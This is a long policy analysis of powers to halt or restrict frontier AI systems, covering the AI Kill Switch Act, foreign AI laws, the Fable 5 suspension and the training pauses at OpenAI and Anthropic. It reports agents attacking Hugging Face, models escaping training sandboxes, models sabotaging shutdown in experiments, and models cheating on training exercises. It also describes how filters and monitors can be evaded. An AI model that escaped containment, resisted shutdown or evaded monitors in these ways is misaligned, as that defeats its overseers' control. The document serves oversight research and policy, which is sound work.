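The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power that federal officials now lack. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

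The US AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies whose AI system cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. They would have to keep the technical ability to shut the system down and report incidents to the department within 15 days. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers, which include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

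The department could then order the company, in proportion to the danger, to limit access, reduce the computing power behind the model, disable one capability or shut the model down. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an emergency order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to decide, and the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation. The bill therefore lacks two of the five parts of a workable condition, a duration and an exit criterion.

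The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), and only systems offered to outsiders. The July attack began in a test and came mostly from an unreleased model. The government could argue that an agent attacking a real company is no longer part of a test, but a court might disagree, and the bill would still not cover the unreleased model.

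Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a break-in, calling it "very unlikely" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He is probably right about an attack in progress, since Hugging Face had stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The objection is weaker against an order meant to prevent a repeat in the following weeks. Thierer also predicts that companies would do only what the government required instead of competing on safety. That may happen, but in 2026 models escaped from tests at four developers that had no such rule to meet.

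Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. As introduced, the rival FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on incident reporting and outside audits. Passing that version without the Kill Switch Act could weaken the states' role and leave federal officials without the power to stop a model.

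### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, has the most complete arrangement in Perez's survey. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Until then, the authority can have one of these systems suspended if it decides the system risks causing serious harm, even without an incident.

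Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization creates an emergency shutdown power. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power would not have covered the theft of data or the break-in at Hugging Face, because neither threatened anyone's life. Perez also doubts that it would work in an emergency, because it belongs to every central government agency and no institution exists to carry it out. The law recommends that companies build in a shutdown function but does not require it.

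Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to order a company to stop breaching its safety duties. The minister must first investigate and find a breach, so this power is more useful at the end of an inquiry than at the start.

China's powers are older and mainly concern what AI services show to the public. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, also require providers to limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to store the records. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, regulators can order it to stop the service altogether. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover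 an internal hacking test.

All these powers are weaker when the developer operates abroad. Vietnam or South Korea could close its own market to OpenAI, which might make the company negotiate, but neither could easily stop a test in an American data centre or check that it had stopped.

### Britain and Australia

Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026, according to Perez, and it still has no law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Its AI Security Institute tests these models but cannot order a developer to change or withdraw one. Other regulators can use general laws such as data protection law, and a court can grant an injunction.

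On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The plan followed the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare statistics portal in June, which the government did not hear about until September. Information Age, an Australian Computer Society magazine, reports that the bill should reach parliament in 2027.

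Nothing in the announced list would let the regulator suspend a model during an inquiry. The penalty for late reporting would still help, because a regulator must know about an incident before it can impose conditions in response. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation into OpenAI.

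### What forty instruments cover

Perez's finding that only seven of forty AI instruments contain a binding stop depends on which instruments he counted. Thirteen are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of which could not bind anyone. All seven binding stops are among the other fifteen, which are national and regional instruments. He also left out older laws that now apply to AI, such as the vehicle codes under which a state can take a driverless car off the road. Binding stops are therefore less rare than his figure suggests, though many are narrow.

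By Perez's count, only three of seven instruments can be used to stop a running system: the EU's AI Act, Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's law. The EU leaves this mostly to companies. The other four instruments cover a service or a customer's use of it. The only instruments aimed at a model's development are voluntary. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

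Another gap concerns who would receive an order. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the tools it uses, the servers and their chips. Different companies often control them. No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so if a developer did not cooperate, an official would have no AI law to use against its cloud supplier.

Perez proposes letting an agency order such suppliers to interrupt an agent when serious harm is imminent. The agency would give its reasons in each order and specify what the developer must do to resume and who certifies that it has done so. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. This proposal is close to an interim condition with all five parts, but no legislature has adopted it.

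### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of past incidents also gives a rough idea of how often courts and regulators intervene. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, which held 1,480 reported harms and near misses in May 2026. He set 80 aside to develop his rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently sorted the rest, recording what stopped each system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Fixed rules settled many of their disagreements, and Perez decided the hard cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

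Only 241 of the remaining incidents involved a stop. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut them off in 34, and built-in technical controls stopped them in 32. Government bodies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, so public authorities stopped the system in about 8% of all the incidents.

These figures probably understate how often someone imposed limits after an incident, because Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. That line is hard to draw. He counted Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol days after one ran into a small child, although both companies were limiting themselves after an incident. The database also contains only publicly reported cases, and a stop that prevented harm is less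 likely to make the news.

Perez's strongest argument for new legal powers comes from the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but the means were missing. In 506 of them (80%), he found that legal authority was missing, not technology. Much of this result follows from his rule that deepfakes and other AI-made content spread on platforms automatically counted as legal gaps. That rule appears in Claude's explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, legal gaps outnumber technical ones by 175 to 126 (58% to 42%). The two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible only 60% of the time. Perez checked 24 difficult cases where their answers matched and changed five.

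The result is reversed for agents. A stop was possible but missing in 35 cases involving agents, and in 30 of them the missing element was technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Six cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to require developers to build in the means of stopping an agent before an official needs to order a stop, as the Kill Switch bill would.

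## Restrictions on released models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can remove a function, add a filter, limit who may use the model and how much, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Any of these can serve as an interim condition, whether an official orders it or the developer chooses it.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early attempt to list ways to restrict released models. They borrowed from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins, and advised developers to prepare the restrictions before an incident and to write the right to use them into customer contracts.

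One argument for partial restrictions is that a developer may hesitate to shut down a model that many businesses depend on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on them. A model can now reach many more people in that time. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it, when it had already been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

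### What each restriction does

Apart from the figure for withdrawal, which comes from the Fable 5 case, the speeds in this table are estimates.

| Restriction | What it stops | Speed | How to check it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a function or tool | Actions through that tool | Minutes, if the developer runs the tool | Try the tool from an ordinary account | Written answers, and tools that customers run |
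| Add a filter | Requests and answers that the filter recognises | Hours to weeks | Repeat the known attack and variations on it | Whatever the filter misses |
| Limit users or regions | Access by people outside the permitted group | Minutes, if the developer knows who they are | Test accounts and login records | Everyone still permitted, including thieves using their accounts |
| Cap volume | Large-scale use | Minutes | Usage records | A single harmful request |
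| Return to an earlier version | Faults that are new in the current version | Minutes to days | Compare answers with saved ones from the earlier version | Faults that both versions share |
| Withdraw the model | New use through the developer | Under five hours | Test accounts | Other models, outside copies and actions under way |

Removing a tool is the most predictable option because it does not depend on how the model behaves. A model disconnected from its web browser cannot browse, whatever a user asks. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest limiting how much text a model can handle at once, which makes long tasks harder, and barring customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes).

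However, many customers connect a model to their own tools, and the developer can't disconnect a tool on a customer's server. It can only stop the model from producing the instructions that operate the tool. Training an ability out of the model is even less dependable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common training method, which rewards a model for the answers people prefer, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

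A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. A developer can quickly make an existing filter stricter but needs time to train a new one. The stricter filter may stop the reported attack but miss a slight variation on it. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Filters work better alongside monitoring, because the developer may notice repeated attempts and close the account.

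A developer can limit access with a list of people to bar or a list of people to admit. O'Brien and colleagues recommend having an approved list ready, so that emergency services, for example, keep access when everyone else loses it. But a developer often can't see who is using its model. It may know which company built a travel app on the model but nothing about the travellers. It can guess a user's country from their internet address, but the user can disguise the address. Attackers can also take over an approved account. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company rejects an approved list for that reason and withdraws the model from everyone.

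Capping how much customers can use a model helps against harm that requires scale, such as millions of fake posts. In another invented scenario, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit for everyone except essential services and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits.

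Developers can already cap use of a model, since they do so for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A cap does little to prevent harm that a single answer can cause, and customers can get around it by spreading requests over many accounts.

Going back to an earlier version of a model is suitable when an update introduced the fault. An official would first need to find out whether the older version has the same fault and whether the developer can still run it. Microsoft's internal AI standard of 2022, which Perez describes, requires staff to write down a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every user. The older version may also have weaker safeguards, so restoring it could bring back dangers that the update had reduced.

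O'Brien and colleagues distinguish three kinds of withdrawal: taking a model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, and destroying the model and its data. They also suggest banning the model's return until independent reviewers approve it. Destroying the model would defeat the purpose of an order to preserve evidence. Unless the withdrawal order covers internal use, the company's staff can keep using a model after customers lose access to it.

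### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version for selected cyber-defenders, had fewer safeguards.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Nobody had shown that the bypass had caused any harm. According to Anthropic, officials did not detail their concern in the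 letter and had offered only spoken evidence.

Unlike a regional limit, a ban on foreign users depends on nationality rather than location, so the order applied to a French engineer in Ohio but not to an American in Paris. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality.

In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Baker McKenzie lawyer Hengesbaugh suggested that the government was relying on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export. He had not seen the order, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same term in a later letter, which supports Hengesbaugh's guess.

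Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. That is quick for a product with so many users, but an agent in the middle of an attack could do a lot of damage in that time.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that it had seen no harmful result, and that models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It also argued that perfect safeguards do not seem possible today, so recalling models over every narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases. The company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and open process set out in statute.

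The evidence published since then mostly favours Anthropic, though it comes from the company itself. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including three from other developers, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them. The government disclosed no specific finding of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse.

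Officials may have had another reason for the order. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. This would explain why the ban was by nationality and why it included Mythos 5, which already ran with fewer filters than Fable 5 and so was hardly affected by a way around them. If that was the main worry, officials could instead have told Anthropic to drop the partner.

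Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic could check whether a customer was on the list, but it could not check users' nationality. An earlier list like this might have spared many users two weeks without Mythos 5, since Anthropic had chosen the model's customers individually from the start.

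Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own customers worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic had given no date for restoring access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An order to restrict a model therefore has to cover these resellers as well as the developer.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

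Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters' account in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

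As an interim condition, the directive was quick and easy to check, but as far as the public accounts show, it had no end date and no criteria for lifting it. Anthropic could not have known on 12 June what would satisfy the government. Its promises about future models have no published end date either, so they may long outlast the dispute over one bypass that led to them.

Approved lists also have critics. On the day Mythos 5 returned to some customers, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Officials could favour some companies over others, and a regulator could reduce this risk by publishing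 the criteria for getting on the list.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much the bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. Officials could write an order that takes effect when a bypass reaches a set score on an agreed scale. But a bypass would score lower whenever a rival released an equally capable model with worse safeguards, so a regulator using the scale would be accepting the standards of the least careful developer.

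### Why halving a fleet works better than halving a model's users

A regulator of driverless cars can let a company keep running part of its fleet during an investigation. On 18 August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its fleet while the department investigated recent incidents in San Francisco. One of Cruise's cars had collided with a fire engine the night before. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The department could suspend Cruise's permits, so the company had good reason to agree to the request.

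Cruise's cars ran the same software and so shared its faults, as copies of an AI model do. Halving the fleet still reduced the danger, because a fault causes harm only when a car meets a situation that triggers it, and then mostly to people nearby. Half as many cars, each driving the same hours, meet about half as many of those situations. If the full fleet would have had two serious collisions on average during the inquiry, half the fleet would have had one. The chance of at least one serious collision would have fallen by less, from about 86% to 63% if collisions are independent.

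On 2 October, while Cruise was operating the smaller fleet, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, concluding that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, which let it keep collecting evidence at less risk to the public.

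If an AI developer instead locks out half its users at random to prevent misuse, a single user planning to attack a power company has a 50% chance of keeping access. With five such users, the chance that at least one keeps access is 97%, and with ten it is 99.9%. Users who are locked out can also open new accounts. Drivers don't try to trigger a car's fault, but hostile users look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, and once one finds a way, others can copy it.

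Limiting the number of agents may not reduce risk proportionally if the agents can communicate. In July, OpenAI's agents set up their own message board and used it to communicate. Testing 600 agents instead of 1,200 would probably not have halved the chance of a break-in, because one agent could tell the rest about a way out.

Halving use reduces harm from a model whose ordinary mistakes hurt one person at a time, such as wrong advice about medicines, because half as many conversations should produce about half as many bad answers. Against misuse, an official would do better to decide who keeps access based on what the developer knows about each user, or to remove the function that makes the misuse dangerous.

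Car regulators have also used software fixes that resemble Anthropic's new filter. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a software update, sent over the internet, that added warnings and checks on the driver. Autopilot stayed available, and no owner had to visit a garage.

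The recall was a final remedy, since the agency had been investigating for more than two years, but the same method could be used for an interim one. In April 2024 the agency opened a new investigation into whether the fix was good enough, because updated cars had crashed. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse that part. Anthropic's customers cannot switch off its filter, which runs on the company's side. The crashes are still a reason to test any software fix both before and after release.

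### Models with published weights

These restrictions fail once a model's weights are public, because the developer no longer controls every copy. O'Brien and colleagues call such limits "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models and leave those models out of their framework. A filter is a separate program, so people who run their own copy can leave it out. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the dangerous one.

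An official could still ask the developer to take down the weights, ask sites such as Hugging Face to delete them, and restrict companies that run the model for paying customers. These steps would slow the model's spread but would not affect copies people already have. The official would probably have to persuade the sites to cooperate, since Perez found no instrument aimed at them in his survey. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require app stores to remove offending apps, and a law could put a similar duty on sites that distribute models.

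Published weights can also undermine restrictions on other models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use one company's leaked model to find ways around the filters on another company's better model, and the second company has to withdraw its model. This is an argument for imposing conditions before a developer publishes weights, because after an incident a regulator can do little more than warn users and restrict the next version.

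### Stopping an agent that is already acting

Withdrawing a model does not always stop the agents that use it. In an agent, the model produces instructions and an ordinary program carries them out using passwords and accounts. The program often runs on another company's server. The table lists Perez's six halting points.

| Point | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
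|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new instructions | The program may carry out the instructions it already has | Developer |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent can't act through that tool | The program may retry or use another tool | Deployer |
| The server running the program | The program stops | The program may start again elsewhere, and the model still serves others | Deployer or cloud company |
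| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The program keeps running, with its requests to tools under way | Developer |
| The processors | The model loses its computing power | Machines that already have chips, because export controls cover buying them, not using them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The machines stop | Effects on other systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Power company or data centre |

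Suppose a shop uses an agent to order stock, and the developer withdraws the model at noon. The program on the shop's server may have ten orders waiting, which it can send without calling the model again. Suppliers will also ship whatever the agent ordered that morning. To stop the waiting orders, the shop must shut down the program or revoke its access to the suppliers' sites, and to undo the morning's orders, someone must cancel each one. Perez points out that no halt at any of the six points reverses what an agent has already done to other systems.

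The Hugging Face attack revealed a seventh point, a shared store of software components through which OpenAI's agents communicated. The agents were supposed to read the store but not change it. Closing it would have cut them off from one another, but not from the internet.

Agents do not reliably stop when told to. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a test with more realistic ones.

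Agents can also be too obedient. When a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, one agent followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator rights. A halt should therefore act on the program and its accounts through controls that the agent can't change, and the system should verify the identity of anyone who orders a halt.

Perez found no law that provides for halts at several points together, so an official would have to write this into the condition. One sensible order is to revoke the agent's accounts first, which blocks instructions already on their way, then stop the program, copy its logs and memory, and finally stop the model. Cutting the power would be a last resort because it can destroy evidence. The developer could do only part of this itself, so it would have to notify every deployer with agents running on the model. Each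 deployer would then have to confirm that its program had stopped and list any orders, payments or messages still pending.

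## Restrictions on training, testing and internal use

Restrictions on customers would not have prevented the best-known AI incidents of summer 2026, because those incidents began in research and testing. OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had removed the hacking safeguards from the models that entered other organisations' computers during tests. In July, agents attacked real targets in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran without the developers' filters. The public could not use any of these models in that form, so an order to withdraw the public versions would have left the versions involved in these incidents running.

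Models used inside the company can also be less predictable than released ones. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training. Staff may work with such a model for weeks before outsiders know it exists.

### What a condition can limit inside a company

| Activity | Possible limit | What the limit misses |
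|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Hold the largest run, or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model | Smaller runs that use the same faulty exercises |
| Evaluations | Stop tests that involve hacking or remove safeguards | The same behaviour in training or office work |
| Tool use | Let the model write text but not run code or operate software | Whatever staff do with the text |
| Internet access | Train and test on a closed network | Attacks on the developer's own systems |
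| Number of agents | Cap how many run at once and block messages between them | Harm that a single agent can cause |
| Internal use | Bar staff from an unreleased model, or from connecting it to company accounts | Training and tests |

Returning to an earlier saved copy of a model loses less work than abandoning the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to cheat on its exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned to cheat, and changed the exercises. An evidence hold should cover the discarded version of the model.

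Capping the number of agents achieves less than it seems to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, 43 of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5. By its counts, the model went beyond its task in nine of those 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, ten would have a 90% chance of including at least one such case, and three would have about a 50% chance. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

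### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and the broader slowdown that followed.

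For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack and repair its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The smaller runs were meant to show, before the large run began, how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

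On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. It then applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and to all hacking-related work. Much of this work was still paused on 18 August, when the company published its account. It was moving safety research to the more secure systems first, which partly answers the objection that stopping a developer also stops its safety work.

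These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company also reports "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research systems. A regulator that ordered the same measures should expect them to cost developers a similar amount, which a smaller developer might not be able to pay.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Ten days earlier it had said it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, without saying how much would be enough.

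### The September pause

Twenty-three days after that restart, another OpenAI model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It used a configuration error to gain limited access and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In August, OpenAI had described network controls designed so that a single compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet, but according to the published accounts, a single configuration error was enough in September.

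NDTV's syndicated story *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's announcement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates it to 20 September. The later date is correct, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after what it described as an 11-day pause. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

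The September pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models, and published accounts mention no exception for smaller runs. Before restarting, it had teams of agents, built on its best hacking models, look for ways out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in services it ran. They escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the software and tightened the network.

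OpenAI reported that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest claim because it doesn't rule out difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used them. OpenAI also chose the testers, and its own models may overlook weaknesses that another company's model would find. It has since set aside computing power to repeat the tests continuously, which is sensible because a model in training may become better at hacking than the models that tested its containment.

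Three days before the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents are based on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. Its guidelines include removing exercises that reward cheating, penalising models that try to exploit their tests and halting when a model too often recognises that it is in a test, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could meet them and still cause harm when staff use it.

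OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart. This is consistent with Fladgate's report that an automatic shutdown failed, but does not confirm it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, did detect the escape.

In November the company announced Control Room, a central off switch for research, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number, and a job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request.

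The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and gave staff another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If those times still apply, an agent whose alert goes to staff for review could run for an hour after detection before the 35 seconds begin.

### Offline training as a condition

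OpenAI now trains its frontier models without the live internet. It built what it calls an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages, where models can practise searching, browsing and using applications. Agents also have coding tools, and can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company thinks neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet.

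Offline training, in which a model uses saved web pages instead of live sites, would make a good interim condition. It lets most work continue, costs less than stopping work entirely, and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. However, the saved pages go out of date, and a model trained only on them may behave differently on live sites.

A closed network usually still has some outside connections. After July, OpenAI kept connections it needed to measure performance, record activity and check identities. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and that each weakness gave them limited internet access. A good order would list every permitted connection with its purpose, and require the developer to test each one before training resumed. An order that said only "no internet access" would let the developer decide which connections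 counted.

A requirement to train models offline would also not cover internal use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of a post OpenAI published on 18 November, staff can connect a model to the wider internet, workplace messages, and the company's code and internal systems. In that post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it monitors every internal use that involves tools and relies more on the model's own good behaviour than it does in training. A model could therefore spend months on a closed network and then get an employee's access to the internet. To close this gap, a regulator could bar staff from giving an unreleased model accounts that can change the company's code or security settings.

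OpenAI has not set a clear test for ending the restriction. It will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems during three hacking tests. An outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. They had not broken out of the test environment. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own.

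It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. By 31 August most had resumed, and the rest were waiting for either human review or a better version of the company's new filter. Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, describes Anthropic's approach as apparently narrower than OpenAI's slowdown. The difference may be reasonable, since Anthropic's models had used access that was already open, while OpenAI's had found a way around a restriction.

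Before restarting its own hacking tests, Anthropic installed a filter that detects when a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and searched the records of recent tests. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no escapes to forbidden outside systems but found configuration mistakes that models had used.

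To restart the outside tests, Anthropic asked every group that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a closed environment by default and to check that it is closed before each evaluation. Before testing begins, the group should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. It should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for routes outside it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. An interim condition on a developer would need similar terms for outside testers, because a ban covering only the company's own premises would not reach them.

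Anthropic had already imposed a broader limit on training in April, before it knew of any of these incidents. It was producing new exercises faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. The company froze all changes to the exercises for about a month, withdrew more than 10% of them for repair and required each repaired exercise to pass a new review. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for too long.

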